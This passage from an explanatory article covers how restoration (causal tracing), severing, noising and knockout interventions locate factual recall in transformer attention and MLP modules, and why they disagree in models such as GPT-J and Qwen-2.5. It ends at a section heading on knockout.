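# Why restoring and severing transformer modules can disagree about where factual information is carried

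## Where a transformer could hold a fact, and how an intervention tests it

A large language model can complete many factual sentences from memory. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a capable model continues with "Seattle". The prompt never mentions the city, so the link between the tower and the city must come from the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, want to know which kind of module a fact depends on. They test this with an intervention, in which they run the model, overwrite the output of a chosen module, let the rest of the computation proceed, and measure how the probability of "Seattle" changes.

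Two standard interventions on the same model can point to different modules. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports this for the Qwen-2.5 models. Putting undamaged outputs back into a damaged run pointed to early attention, while freezing modules at their damaged values pointed to the MLPs. Whether the results conflict depends on what each experiment measures and on what it means for a module to carry a fact.

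### The residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show the split for this very name: "The Space Needle" becomes "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The model turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and every layer then adds two more vectors to it:

h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

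Here i is the token's position, l is the layer, a_i(l) is the output of the attention module and m_i(l) is the output of the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector h the residual stream. The stream does no computing of its own. It is a running total, as one sees by writing it out over all L layers:

h_i(L) = h_i(0) + a_i(1) + m_i(1) + … + a_i(L) + m_i(L)

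The model derives its prediction from the final vector at the last token of the prompt, here "downtown".

A module's output stays in the total unless a later module adds something that cancels it, so a module in layer 3 can directly affect one in layer 30. Overwriting one term changes the total by the difference between the old and new values, but it also changes the input of every later module at that position, which changes what those modules add. Attention then spreads the change to later positions. The shift in the probability of "Seattle" combines all these effects.

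The two kinds of module differ in what they take as input. Leaving out a normalisation step:

a_i(l) = attn(h_1(l−1), …, h_i(l−1))

m_i(l) = MLP(h_i(l−1) + a_i(l))

Attention at position i uses the vectors at that position and every earlier one, while an MLP uses only the vector at position i. Only attention can therefore move information between positions, and Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) base their experiments on this difference in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*.

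The equation for m_i(l) also shows that the MLP's input includes the attention output of the same layer. Damage to attention therefore affects the MLP in that layer, whereas damage to the MLP affects attention only from the next layer on. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model used in many of these studies, is an exception because it runs the two modules in parallel, so the MLP does not receive its own layer's attention output.

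### Why the last subject token matters

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object: the Space Needle, its location, Seattle. Most of their experiments focus on the position of the last subject token, which here is "le".

GPT, Llama and Qwen models cannot attend to later tokens, so "le" is the only one of the four subject positions that can draw on the whole name. But "le" alone barely identifies the subject, because many English words end in it. An MLP at that position can retrieve something about the Space Needle only after attention has brought in "Space" and "Need". So even if a model stored all its facts in its MLPs, it would still need early attention at the last subject token, and damaging that attention could well prevent it from answering correctly.

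*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the account from earlier work. Early attention gathers the subject's name into its last token, early MLPs then enrich that position with attributes of the subject, and attention at the end of the prompt later picks out the attribute that the relation calls for. To test for the enrichment, Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the last subject token into a ranking of the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, far above the share at other positions. The averaged embeddings of the name's tokens gave only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J, so most of the information must come from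 the layers. The conversion is approximate, especially in early layers, but the rise is too steep for that to explain it. Geva and colleagues also stopped the end of the prompt from attending to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent.

The last subject token is only a rule of thumb, however. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the source of the Space Needle prompt, reports exceptions. The decisive token is "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", and to predict where Madame de Montesson died, the model seems to rely mostly on "Madame". *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across a whole domain, the names of drug groups, where interventions on the middle tokens had much larger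 effects than interventions on the final one. An experiment that tests only the last subject token would miss much of what happens with such names.

Backward-only attention cannot be the full explanation either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers four models, two of which, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion language models that fill in masked words and attend in both directions. In those two, any subject position could in principle gather the whole name, yet the same early site appeared at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs. Dream started from Qwen's weights and may have inherited this pattern, but that cannot explain the result in LLaDA.

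### The clean run and the corrupted run

To find which modules a fact depends on, researchers compare a run in which the model gets the fact right with a similar run in which it does not. Most later work has copied the pair of runs that Meng and colleagues set up. In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt, and the experimenter saves every activation (intermediate vector). In the corrupted run, the experimenter uses the same prompt but adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens before the first layer, leaving the embeddings of "is in downtown" unchanged. Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with a spread three times the standard deviation of token embeddings, and repeated each corrupted run ten times with fresh noise.

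If P[o] is the probability of the right answer in the clean run and P*[o] its probability in the corrupted run, the total effect is the difference:

TE = P[o] − P*[o]

Averaged over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) completes correctly, the probability of the correct answer was 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.47 per cent in the corrupted one. Meng and colleagues call this difference the total effect and report its average as 18.6 percentage points. The experimenter then tries to recover the lost probability by repairing parts of the corrupted run, or to reproduce the loss by damaging parts of the clean one.

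The gap varies a great deal. In Hase and colleagues' Space Needle example, where the prompt ends in "the city of", the probability of "Seattle" drops from 0.923 to 0.001. An intervention that raised the probability by 0.1 would close over half of the average gap in GPT-2 XL but only about a ninth of this one. Hase and colleagues therefore divide by the total effect, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses a similar measure to compare models. This literature contains both raw and normalised figures, so readers should check which kind a paper reports before comparing its numbers with another paper's.

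Comparing two runs also limits what an experiment can find. In their guide *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that the experimenter traces only the difference between the two prompts. They contrast "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". The experiment will detect components that handle the person, but it will miss components that only establish that a country must come next, because they do the same thing in both runs. Likewise, adding noise to "The Space Needle" reveals modules that depend on the name, but a module that only detects that "downtown" calls for a city may matter to the answer and still show no effect.

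### Sufficient and necessary

An experimenter can put a module's clean output into the corrupted run. If the right answer returns, that output is sufficient to restore it. The experimenter can also disrupt the module's output in the clean run, and the output is necessary to maintain the right answer if that answer then disappears. These terms come from Heimersheim and Nanda, who point out that neither property implies the other.

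An example with two modules shows why. Suppose either module could supply "Seattle" without the other. Repairing one then restores the answer, while spoiling one leaves the answer intact, so each module is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the answer instead needs both modules, spoiling either one loses it and repairing only one doesn't restore it, so each is necessary but not sufficient. Real effects come in degrees, and most modules are partly sufficient and partly necessary.

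Both "sufficient" and "necessary" are relative to the rest of the run. "Sufficient" means sufficient given everything else in the corrupted run, including the unaltered relation words and every later module with its weights intact. A restored attention output can therefore bring back "Seattle" without containing it, as long as it contains something from which the later modules can produce "Seattle". "Necessary" means necessary given everything else in the clean run, which may include a substitute for the severed module.

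Restoring late modules is also harder to interpret. A saved activation from layer 20 of the clean run is the product of twenty layers of clean processing, and putting it into the corrupted run brings in the results of them all. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as a crucial intuition about restoration. Restoring a module may fully recover the answer even if that module only passed on what earlier modules had computed.

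### Three things "carries" can mean

A researcher who concludes that early attention carries the fact about the Space Needle could mean any of three things. The module might pass on information that the answer depends on. It might compute the fact, taking in the tower's name and outputting the city or something that already singles out the city. Or it might store the association between the tower and Seattle in its own weights.

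Attention at "le" can satisfy the claim about passing on but fail the other two. It fetches "Space" and "Need", which the model requires to produce "Seattle", but its output need not contain anything about Seattle. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a result from LLaDA-8B that is consistent with this. Restoring the attention output of layer 0 together with the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 8, all at the subject tokens, gave an effect of 0.943, as large as that of restoring layers 0 to 8 entirely (0.936). Restoring either part alone had a smaller effect. These figures establish only that the two parts produce the full effect together, though the natural reading is that attention supplies the name and the MLPs look up the fact.

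A module can help compute a fact without storing any of it. If one module produced the answer from the name by itself, its weights would be the obvious place to look for the link between them. Hochman and colleagues tested how many layers are involved by giving LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looking for irreducible sets of layers. Processing the name through such a set is enough to get the right answer, and removing any layer from the set loses it. For most facts, such a set contained more than one layer, and most facts had at least one alternative set. A layer in a set might extract part of the answer from its weights. But it might only convert the name into a form that a later layer can use, or convert an extracted value into a form from which the model can decode the answer, so some layers may store nothing about Merkel even though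 each is necessary within its set.

The architecture does not determine where facts are stored either, since attention modules and MLPs both have weights that could hold them. In the common picture, attention moves information and MLPs store it, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes probing and editing studies as strong evidence for storage in MLPs. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a single-layer transformer can answer every question in an artificial fact-recall task if either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts, so it can trade storage in one for storage in the other. The proof concerns what such a network could do, and large trained models may behave differently, but Geva and colleagues found signs of attention storage in GPT-2 and GPT-J.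 They examined cases in which attention delivered the right answer to the end of the prompt. In 30.2 per cent of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention module) already linked the subject to that answer.

Meng and colleagues distinguished recall from storage, treating their interventions on activations as evidence about which modules take part in recall and then altering weights to study storage. Later authors often infer storage directly from evidence about recall. Choe and colleagues see large restoration effects in Qwen's early attention and write that the model stores factual associations there. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) infers instead that knowledge about entities is stored primarily in MLPs, because disabling MLPs did more harm than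 disabling attention across 100 entities. Both sets of experiments changed module outputs but not weights, so they are evidence about what passes through a module and, with more care, about what it computes. Neither result is enough to show where facts are stored without a further argument.

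## What restoration, severing and knockout each measure

Restoration and severing both start with the corrupted run, in which noise obscures the subject, and put clean activations back into it. Noising and knockout start with the clean run and damage it. All four usually measure the change in the probability of the right answer, which makes them look more alike than they are. They differ in which run the experimenter modifies and in what the experimenter then holds fixed.

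### Restoration

Restoration, which many papers call causal tracing or denoising, takes four steps:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every activation.
2. Add noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, run the model again, and record the probability of "Seattle", P*[o].
3. Repeat the noisy run with the same noise, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value and let everything downstream respond.
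4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the probability in step 3.

When the activation is a hidden state h_i(l), the value of the residual stream at token i after layer l, the result is that state's indirect effect:

IE = P*[o; h_i(l) clean] − P*[o]

The mean over many facts is the average indirect effect, or AIE. The name comes from mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference that separates the routes by which a cause reaches its outcome. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, give the general form, where X is the input (1 for clean, 0 for corrupted), M is the part of the model under study and Y is the outcome:

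IE = Y(X←0, M(X←1)) − Y(X←0)

M behaves as if the subject were intact while the rest of the model receives the noise. Farahani and Johansson point out that direct and indirect effects have several definitions, and that this one is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "natural" indirect effect. A researcher with purely observational data cannot see both values of X for the same case, but an experimenter can run a model on the same case with each value.

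The experimenter can restore a whole hidden state or only the output of one module, and these are very different interventions. With a star for corrupted values, the gap between the clean and corrupted states is a sum over everything that the layers have written so far:

h_i(l) − h*_i(l) = [h_i(0) − h*_i(0)] + Σ [a_i(k) − a*_i(k)] + Σ [m_i(k) − m*_i(k)], for k = 1 to l

Restoring the state at layer 15 removes the whole difference between the corrupted and clean states there, which is the sum of the noise on the embedding and the errors of fifteen attention modules and fifteen MLPs. Restoring only the MLP output of layer 15 corrects one term in that sum.

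### What restoration found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues ran both versions on GPT-2 XL in 2022, using the 1,000 facts for which noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the last subject token, the AIE of a hidden state peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15 of 48, so restoring a single vector recovered nearly half of the loss. This conflicts with the paper's appendix, which puts the probability after restoration at that layer at 15.0 per cent, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points over the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues were not surprised by strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction. Their new finding was the strong effect much earlier, at the end of the subject's name.

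Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module generally had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten layers together, from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it. At the last subject token, the AIE then reached 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. The MLP peak, at layer 17, came from restoring layers 13 to 22, so it cannot be attributed to any one of them. A later section covers how the number of layers restored together affects the results.

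Restoration favours MLPs over attention in GPT-2 XL only at the end of the subject's name. At the last token of the prompt, restoring ten attention outputs around layer 32 raised the probability of the right answer from 8.47 to 16.5 per cent. That gain of 8.0 points is larger than the gain from restoring MLPs at the subject.

An average at a fixed location also hides a good deal of variation, because the layer and token that matter most differ between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each fact, restoring it brought the probability to 19.5 per cent on average. Restoring the most effective run of ten MLP outputs in each prompt brought it to 23.6 per cent, not far below the 27.0 per cent of the clean run. Selecting the best result each time inflates these figures, because some of the high values will be luck.

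The AIEs can't be treated as shares of a whole, even though 6.6 and 1.6 add up to nearly 8.7. The 8.7 is for a single state, while the other two figures are for windows of ten layers, and much of what one restored window writes may also reach the answer through modules in another. The effects of neighbouring hidden states overlap even more, since the state at layer 16 is the state at layer 15 plus two further terms.

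*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reproduces the average effects that Meng and colleagues reported and finds the same separation between MLPs and attention, though the pattern is less stable than they described. The separation does not carry over to a grammatical task, making a noun agree with its determiner ("this book", "these books"), where the MLPs had their strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, above the attention peak at about layer 25. Restoration therefore does not find an early MLP site followed by a late attention site on every task, so this pattern is not a fixed property of the architecture.

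Researchers still use the method in much the same form. *PRISM Edit* (2026), a study of facts that change over time, adds noise either to the subject or to the words that give the date, then restores the full state, the MLP output alone or the attention output alone. In LLaMA-3 and GPT-J, the effects for the date appeared in earlier layers than those for the subject. The paper describes restoring one module while the other stays corrupted as a measure of each component's "independent causal contribution", which is too strong because the other module stays corrupted only at the layer of the intervention. All later MLP and attention modules respond to the restored output, so some of the effect credited to an attention output may well come from MLPs in later layers.

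### Severing

Severing is a way to stop some of those later modules from responding. Meng and colleagues introduced it to find out whether a clean state at the subject token needs the MLPs above it in order to bring the answer back. The procedure extends restoration:

1. Save the activations of the clean run and of the corrupted run.
2. Start the corrupted run again with the same noise, and restore the hidden state h_i(l) to its clean value.
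3. At the same token i, hold every module of one kind, say the MLPs, at its output from the corrupted run, so that it cannot react to the restored state.
4. Record the probability of the right answer, and subtract P*[o] to get the severed effect.
5. Repeat for every layer l, and compare the resulting curve with the ordinary restoration curve.

For the MLPs, the severed effect and its distance from the ordinary effect are:

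IE_sev(l) = P*[o; h_i(l) clean, m_i frozen] − P*[o]

gap(l) = IE(l) − IE_sev(l)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted one, and that restoring the state of "le" at layer 5 raises it to 0.60. The ordinary effect is then 0.50. If the same restoration raises the probability only to 0.15 when the MLPs are frozen, the severed effect is 0.05 and the gap is 0.45. Nearly all the benefit of restoring the state therefore depended on the MLPs changing their outputs in response. If freezing attention instead gives a probability of 0.58, the gap for attention is 0.02.

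GPT-2 XL behaved broadly like this. With the MLPs frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Meng and colleagues saw no such transition when they froze attention, and concluded that MLP computation in the middle layers is essential to recall. Most of their plots of individual facts follow the average, but some do not. For a few subjects, restoring the last token had little effect even without severing, and in one case it made the right answer less likely, so severing had hardly any effect to remove.

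Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the test on GPT-J with the earlier study's code and 501 facts. Freezing attention at the last subject token did not change the curve. Freezing the MLPs produced a large gap between the curves with and without freezing. The gap shrank after layer 8, and the team chose to write new facts into layers 3 to 8.

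The original description specifies the token at which Meng and colleagues froze the modules but does not list the layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), a replication in a language model built without the transformer's attention and MLP modules, describes saving the corrupted contributions of all layers, from 1 to L, and putting them all back at the token under study. In a transformer, freezing all layers gives the same result as freezing only those above layer l, where the state is restored, provided that the noise is the same. A module at or below layer l computes its output before the restored state enters the run, so it already has its corrupted value and freezing it changes nothing.

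Later versions of the test differ in what they restore. Farahani and Johansson adapted it to ATLAS, a model that looks up documents before it answers. By their description, they restore the output of one kind of module while resetting the other kind to its corrupted values. They call these values "zero states", which could be confused with setting a module to zero, but in severing, a frozen module still writes to the residual stream what it computed from the noisy name.

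### What the gap under severing leaves out

In causal terms, the severed curve is a path-specific effect: the part of the restored state's influence that reaches the answer without passing through the frozen modules. The gap is the part that severing removes. Both quantities measure only influence that starts at the restored state, which limits what they can show about a module.

The restored state already contains whatever the modules below it wrote in the clean run. Suppose that attention in layers 1 and 2 fetched "Space" and "Need" into the position of "le". Restoring the state at layer 5 also restores the fetched name. Freezing attention at that token afterwards cannot remove it, so the curve barely moves. Restoring only the attention outputs of layers 1 and 2 could still bring back much of the answer, so a large restoration effect for early attention and a null result for severed attention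 can both be correct for the same model. Choe and colleagues make the related argument that severing does not suppress attention's influence enough to reflect its contribution to recall.

The noise is another reason to expect little effect from severing attention. In the severed run, "The", "Space" and "Need" are still corrupted at every layer, because restoring "le" cannot affect tokens that come before it. An attention module above the restored state therefore has no clean copy of the earlier name tokens to read. It can respond only by weighting the corrupted tokens differently or by reading the restored position itself. Freezing it removes little useful computation, whatever the same module does in the clean run. An MLP at "le" takes only that token's vector as input, and the vector is now clean. The comparison is thus more likely to show an effect for MLPs than for attention, although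 the large MLP gap is still real.

Severing attention at "le" also leaves later tokens able to attend to "le". The attention module at "downtown" moves information from "le" to "downtown", and its output belongs to that later position, so the freeze does not block it. A flat curve is therefore not evidence that attention is unimportant to the answer, or even to getting information out of the subject's name. Similarly, MLPs at later tokens continue to run when the experimenter freezes those at the subject. When Meng and colleagues write of paths that avoid MLP computations, they mean MLP computations at one token.

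The horizontal axis of a severing plot shows the layer of the restored state, which is easily mistaken for the layer of the module. A large gap at layer 3 implicates the MLPs above layer 3 as a group, and we can learn which of them matter from where the gap closes. In GPT-J it shrinks after layer 8, which suggests that the MLPs have made most of their contribution by then. In any model, the gap must be zero at the top layer, because a state restored there has no later modules left to freeze. We therefore learn something about how these models recall facts from the gap closing early, with most of the network still to come.

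The gaps for MLPs and attention also do not divide the restored state's effect into separate shares. Some routes run from the restored state through attention and then an MLP at the same token, so freezing either kind of module blocks them. Other routes pass through neither module at that token, as when attention at a later token reads the restored state directly. The overlap was extreme in the Mamba replication, where severing one component's output necessarily severed two others that feed it. The replication also found that Mamba divides early recall between its components less cleanly than transformers do.

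Finally, a frozen module may push the model towards a wrong answer. An MLP that received a noisy name may have produced an output that favours another city, and the severed run keeps that output. The gap then includes the effect of this misleading output as well as the loss of the MLP's helpful response. This could make the MLPs look more necessary than they would if the experimenter removed their outputs.

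### Noising

Noising reverses the direction of restoration. The clean run is now the background, and the experimenter introduces a single piece of damage:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the intact prompt and record the probability of the right answer, P[o].
3. Repeat the clean run, but overwrite one module's output (or one hidden state) with its corrupted value.
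4. Subtract the new probability from P[o].

noising effect = P[o] − P[o; m_i(l) corrupted]

A large positive value means that the correct output was necessary, in the sense of the previous section. The noising effect can differ from the restoration effect because a module's effect may depend on the state of the modules around it.

Names are no guide to the direction of an experiment. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) puts a corrupted hidden state into a clean run and calls the procedure causal tracing, the term that Meng and colleagues use for the opposite operation. It also corrupts the prompt by replacing a token instead of adding noise, and it measures the loss on a logarithmic scale:

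C = log p(answer, clean) − log p(answer, patched)

On this scale, a fall in probability from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as much as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01, although the first fall is forty times as large in plain probability.

### Knockout

Knockout also damages a clean run, but it needs no corrupted run to supply the damage. In the usual version the experimenter sets a module's output to zero:

1. Run the model on the intact prompt and record the outcome of interest.
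2. Run it again with a_i(l) = 0 or m_i(l) = 0 at the chosen token, often over several consecutive layers.
3. Compare the two outcomes.

If the outcome is the probability of the right answer, the effect of setting the module's output to zero is P[o] − P[o; m_i(l) = 0]. Knockout removes everything the module writes, including whatever noising leaves unchanged because the two runs share it. It can therefore detect a module that performs the same necessary function for every prompt, but it does not distinguish that function from recall of the fact. Another difficulty is that the module may never produce zero in normal use.

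A more selective version blocks the connection between two positions and leaves the attention module otherwise running. Geva and colleagues call it attention knockout. Each attention head scores the positions it can read, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. To stop position r from reading position c at a given layer, the experimenter sets the corresponding entry in every head's mask to minus infinity:

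M_rc = −∞

The softmax then gives position c a weight of zero. The remaining weights must still sum to one, so the heads also put more weight on the other positions. Blocking a single layer may have little effect, because the information could have crossed in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and block a window of layers to reduce it.

### What knockout found in GPT-2 and GPT-J

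Geva and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of factual statements, and kept those that each model completed correctly: 1,209 for GPT-2 (the 1.5-billion-parameter version) and 1,199 for GPT-J. They first blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to the other positions, over nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent, as described in the previous section. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and the effect came in earlier layers. The relation still had its effect in earlier layers than the subject when the two changed places in the sentence. The last position seems to receive information about the requested attribute first, and only then information about the subject.

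Geva and colleagues contrast this experiment with restoration. Restoration finds states that contain enough information to bring the answer back, whereas blocking a connection shows where important information moves. For example, a hidden state at "le" may have a large restoration effect at layer 15 even if attention doesn't move its content to another position until layer 30, because the residual stream carries the restored content forward until then.

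To compare the two kinds of module at the last subject token, they set ten consecutive layers of MLP or attention outputs to zero:

a_i(k) = 0 or m_i(k) = 0, for k = l to min(l + 9, L)

This experiment measured the attributes rate, the share of subject-related words among the top 50 described in the previous section, rather than the probability of the answer. Removing early MLP outputs in GPT-2 lowered the rate at layer 40 by about 88 per cent on average, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 per cent. GPT-J showed a similar trend. This is good evidence that the early MLPs write most of the subject-related content, but weaker evidence about the answer itself, since a vector can lose many words associated with the Space Needle and keep "Seattle", or lose "Seattle" and keep the others.

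The modest effect of removing attention is a little surprising if early attention has to supply the subject's name. Attention in the 38 layers of GPT-2 outside the ten-layer window may be able to supply the name later. Alternatively, the last token of many names may be informative enough to yield some related words by itself. The attributes rate cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In a further experiment, Geva and colleagues converted each layer's attention output at the last position of the prompt into a ranking of the vocabulary, and counted an extraction whenever the top word was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, at least one layer's attention output passed this test for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, against 31.3 per cent for the MLP outputs. Blocking the last position from reading the subject tokens reduced the attention rate to 30.2 per cent. Blocking it from reading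 all non-subject tokens, including itself, reduced the rate to 31.5 per cent, or to 42.1 per cent if it could still read itself. When the last position could read only itself and the last subject token, the rate was 44.4 per cent, so those two positions hold much of what extraction requires, but evidently not all of it.

In these cases, attention did more than copy the most prominent word from the subject. The right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the last subject token, but first in the attention output. The heads still depended on earlier MLP processing. When Geva and colleagues fed later attention modules the subject vectors from early layers, before the enrichment was complete, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Doing the same to the other words lowered the rate less.

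In these results, attention plays a substantial part in recall, even though severing attention had almost no effect in the same family of models. The two findings are compatible because the extracting heads write at the end of the prompt, while Meng and colleagues froze attention at the subject.

The table compares the procedures. "Held fixed" means held fixed after the intervention, while the rest of the run continues.

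| Procedure | Background run | What the experimenter changes | What is held fixed | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a hidden state | Corrupted | One state, to its clean value | Nothing further | Does this state contain enough to bring the answer back? |
| Restoring module outputs | Corrupted | Outputs of one kind of module, often over several layers, to their clean values | Nothing further | Are these outputs enough to bring the answer back, given the later modules? |
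| Severing | Corrupted | One hidden state, to its clean value | All modules of one kind at that token, at their corrupted values | Does the restored state need later modules of this kind, at this token, to have its effect? |
| Noising | Clean | One module output or hidden state, to its corrupted value | Nothing further | Does the answer depend on the subject information that passes through here? |
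| Module knockout | Clean | Outputs of one kind of module, usually to zero | Nothing further | Does the outcome depend on anything these modules write? |
| Attention knockout | Clean | Attention weights from one position to another, to zero | Nothing further | Does important information move directly between these positions in these layers? |

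## Models in which restoration points to attention and severing to the MLP

Restoration and severing first disagreed in GPT-J. In 2022 Meng and colleagues repeated their GPT-2 XL restoration experiments on GPT-J, using the same 501 facts that they used for severing. As in GPT-2 XL, MLPs were important at the end of the subject's name and attention was important at the end of the prompt. But restoring ten attention outputs together also had a strong effect in the earliest layers at the last subject token, where it had little effect in GPT-2 XL.

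Severing attention at the same token had almost no effect, unlike severing the MLPs, and Meng and colleagues relied on that result. They thought the early effect probably came from attention recognising a name of several tokens and joining them into one unit ("chunking"), and they concluded that attention was not an important mediator of recall about the subject.

This reading is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by checking whether the effect disappeared for single-token names. The flat severing curve also supports it only weakly, because the curve leaves out whatever attention added in layers below the restored state, which could be much more than the combined tokens of a name.

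The anomaly concerned one model and took up a few lines of an appendix. Three years later, in a November 2025 EMNLP paper, Choe and colleagues reported the same disagreement across the Qwen-2.5 family but drew the opposite conclusion about where factual information is carried.

### Restoration in seventeen models

Choe and colleagues tested five GPT models, three LLaMA models, five Qwen-2.5 models and four DeepSeek-R1 distillations, ranging from 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The distillations are Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further to imitate its reasoning model, R1, so their results are not independent evidence about a fourth family of base model. The prompts were samples of 100 from CounterFact that the models completed correctly, and the noise had three times the standard deviation of the subject embeddings.

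The main text shows one small model from each group. In the early layers of GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoration had its largest effects in the MLPs at the last subject token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek distillation of the same size, restoring the early attention layers had notably large effects. Choe and colleagues conclude that in Qwen-based models the earliest attention modules contribute more to recall than the MLPs do.

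Their appendix, which covers the other thirteen models, supports a weaker claim. They write that attention and MLP modules both contribute in the early layers of the Qwen family, and that the models seem to use the two jointly. The larger Qwen models thus differ from LLaMA in having a strong early attention effect, but they may also have an MLP effect.

DeepSeek's distilled models generally behaved like the models they were built on. Those built on Qwen showed early effects in both attention and MLP modules, while the one built on LLaMA-3.1-8B showed no clear effect for attention. The difference between the two families persisted after DeepSeek's further training, so it probably comes from the architecture or the original training.

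### Severing gives the same answer everywhere

Choe and colleagues then severed attention or the MLPs, first in layers 0 to 15 and later across all layers. In every model family, severing early MLPs at the last subject token removed a large part of the AIE. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, severing early attention removed little of it, even though restoring attention had a strong effect.

One possible reason was that they had severed the wrong layers. They therefore found the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated, severed those, and measured how far the AIE fell.

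| Model | Module with the main early restoration effect | Fall in AIE after severing attention | Fall in AIE after severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLP | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | −0.14% | 83.60% |

The negative figure means that the AIE rose very slightly, which is effectively no change. In all four models, severing the MLPs reduced the AIE far more than severing attention did. The models differ under restoration but hardly at all under severing. Qwen's attention figure is within three points of LLaMA's, and Choe and colleagues give no margins of error for their sample of 100 facts, so the difference may be noise.

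The two drops add up to slightly more than 100 per cent in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA, presumably because some paths to the answer pass through both kinds of module.

Choe and colleagues attribute the small figures for attention to its structure. They argue that information can still travel by another path when one attention layer is severed, whereas an MLP works on each token separately and severing it interrupts the flow directly. They conclude that severing fails to suppress attention's influence and so understates its contribution.

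GPT-2 XL poses a problem for this argument. Its attention modules also offer alternative paths, yet severing those modules removed nearly a third of the AIE, even though restoration favoured the MLPs in this model. If alternative paths explain the result in Qwen, Qwen must have more or better ones than GPT-2 XL, which the study did not test. The argument also treats the restoration result as correct, when one could equally trust the severing result and conclude that restoration overstates the role of attention. Choosing between these interpretations requires further evidence, and Choe and colleagues offer two kinds.

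### Concentration is not size

The first is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Choe and colleagues apply it to the effects of a module across the layers of a model:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2L Σ_i x_i)

Here x_i is the normalised AIE of layer i, and L is the number of layers. The sum in the numerator compares every layer with every other. G is 0 if all layers have the same effect, and reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/L if one layer has the whole effect. In a deep model, this maximum is close to 1.

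In the Qwen-2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek models, the effect of attention came largely from the fourth layer. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the effects of both modules were more even. Choe and colleagues take this as further evidence that attention is important in Qwen.

The Gini coefficient doesn't depend on the overall size of the effects, so multiplying every x_i by ten leaves G unchanged. Suppose that in a four-layer model, restoring attention gives effects of 0.04, 0, 0 and 0, while restoring the MLPs gives 0.10 in every layer. The coefficient is 0.75 for attention and 0 for the MLPs, although the MLP effects add up to ten times as much. A high value therefore means that a module's effect comes from few layers, but the effect may still be small.

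Their results may include a case of this. In the GPT and LLaMA families, only GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large departed from the even spread, yet Choe and colleagues saw no clear attention effect at the last subject token in GPT-2 Small.

The coefficient is more useful for choosing where to sever. The test severed modules in the layers with the most concentrated effect, so the small fall in Qwen is unlikely to result from picking layers in which attention did nothing. This makes the disagreement with restoration clearer but does not resolve it.

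### Knockout as a tie-breaker

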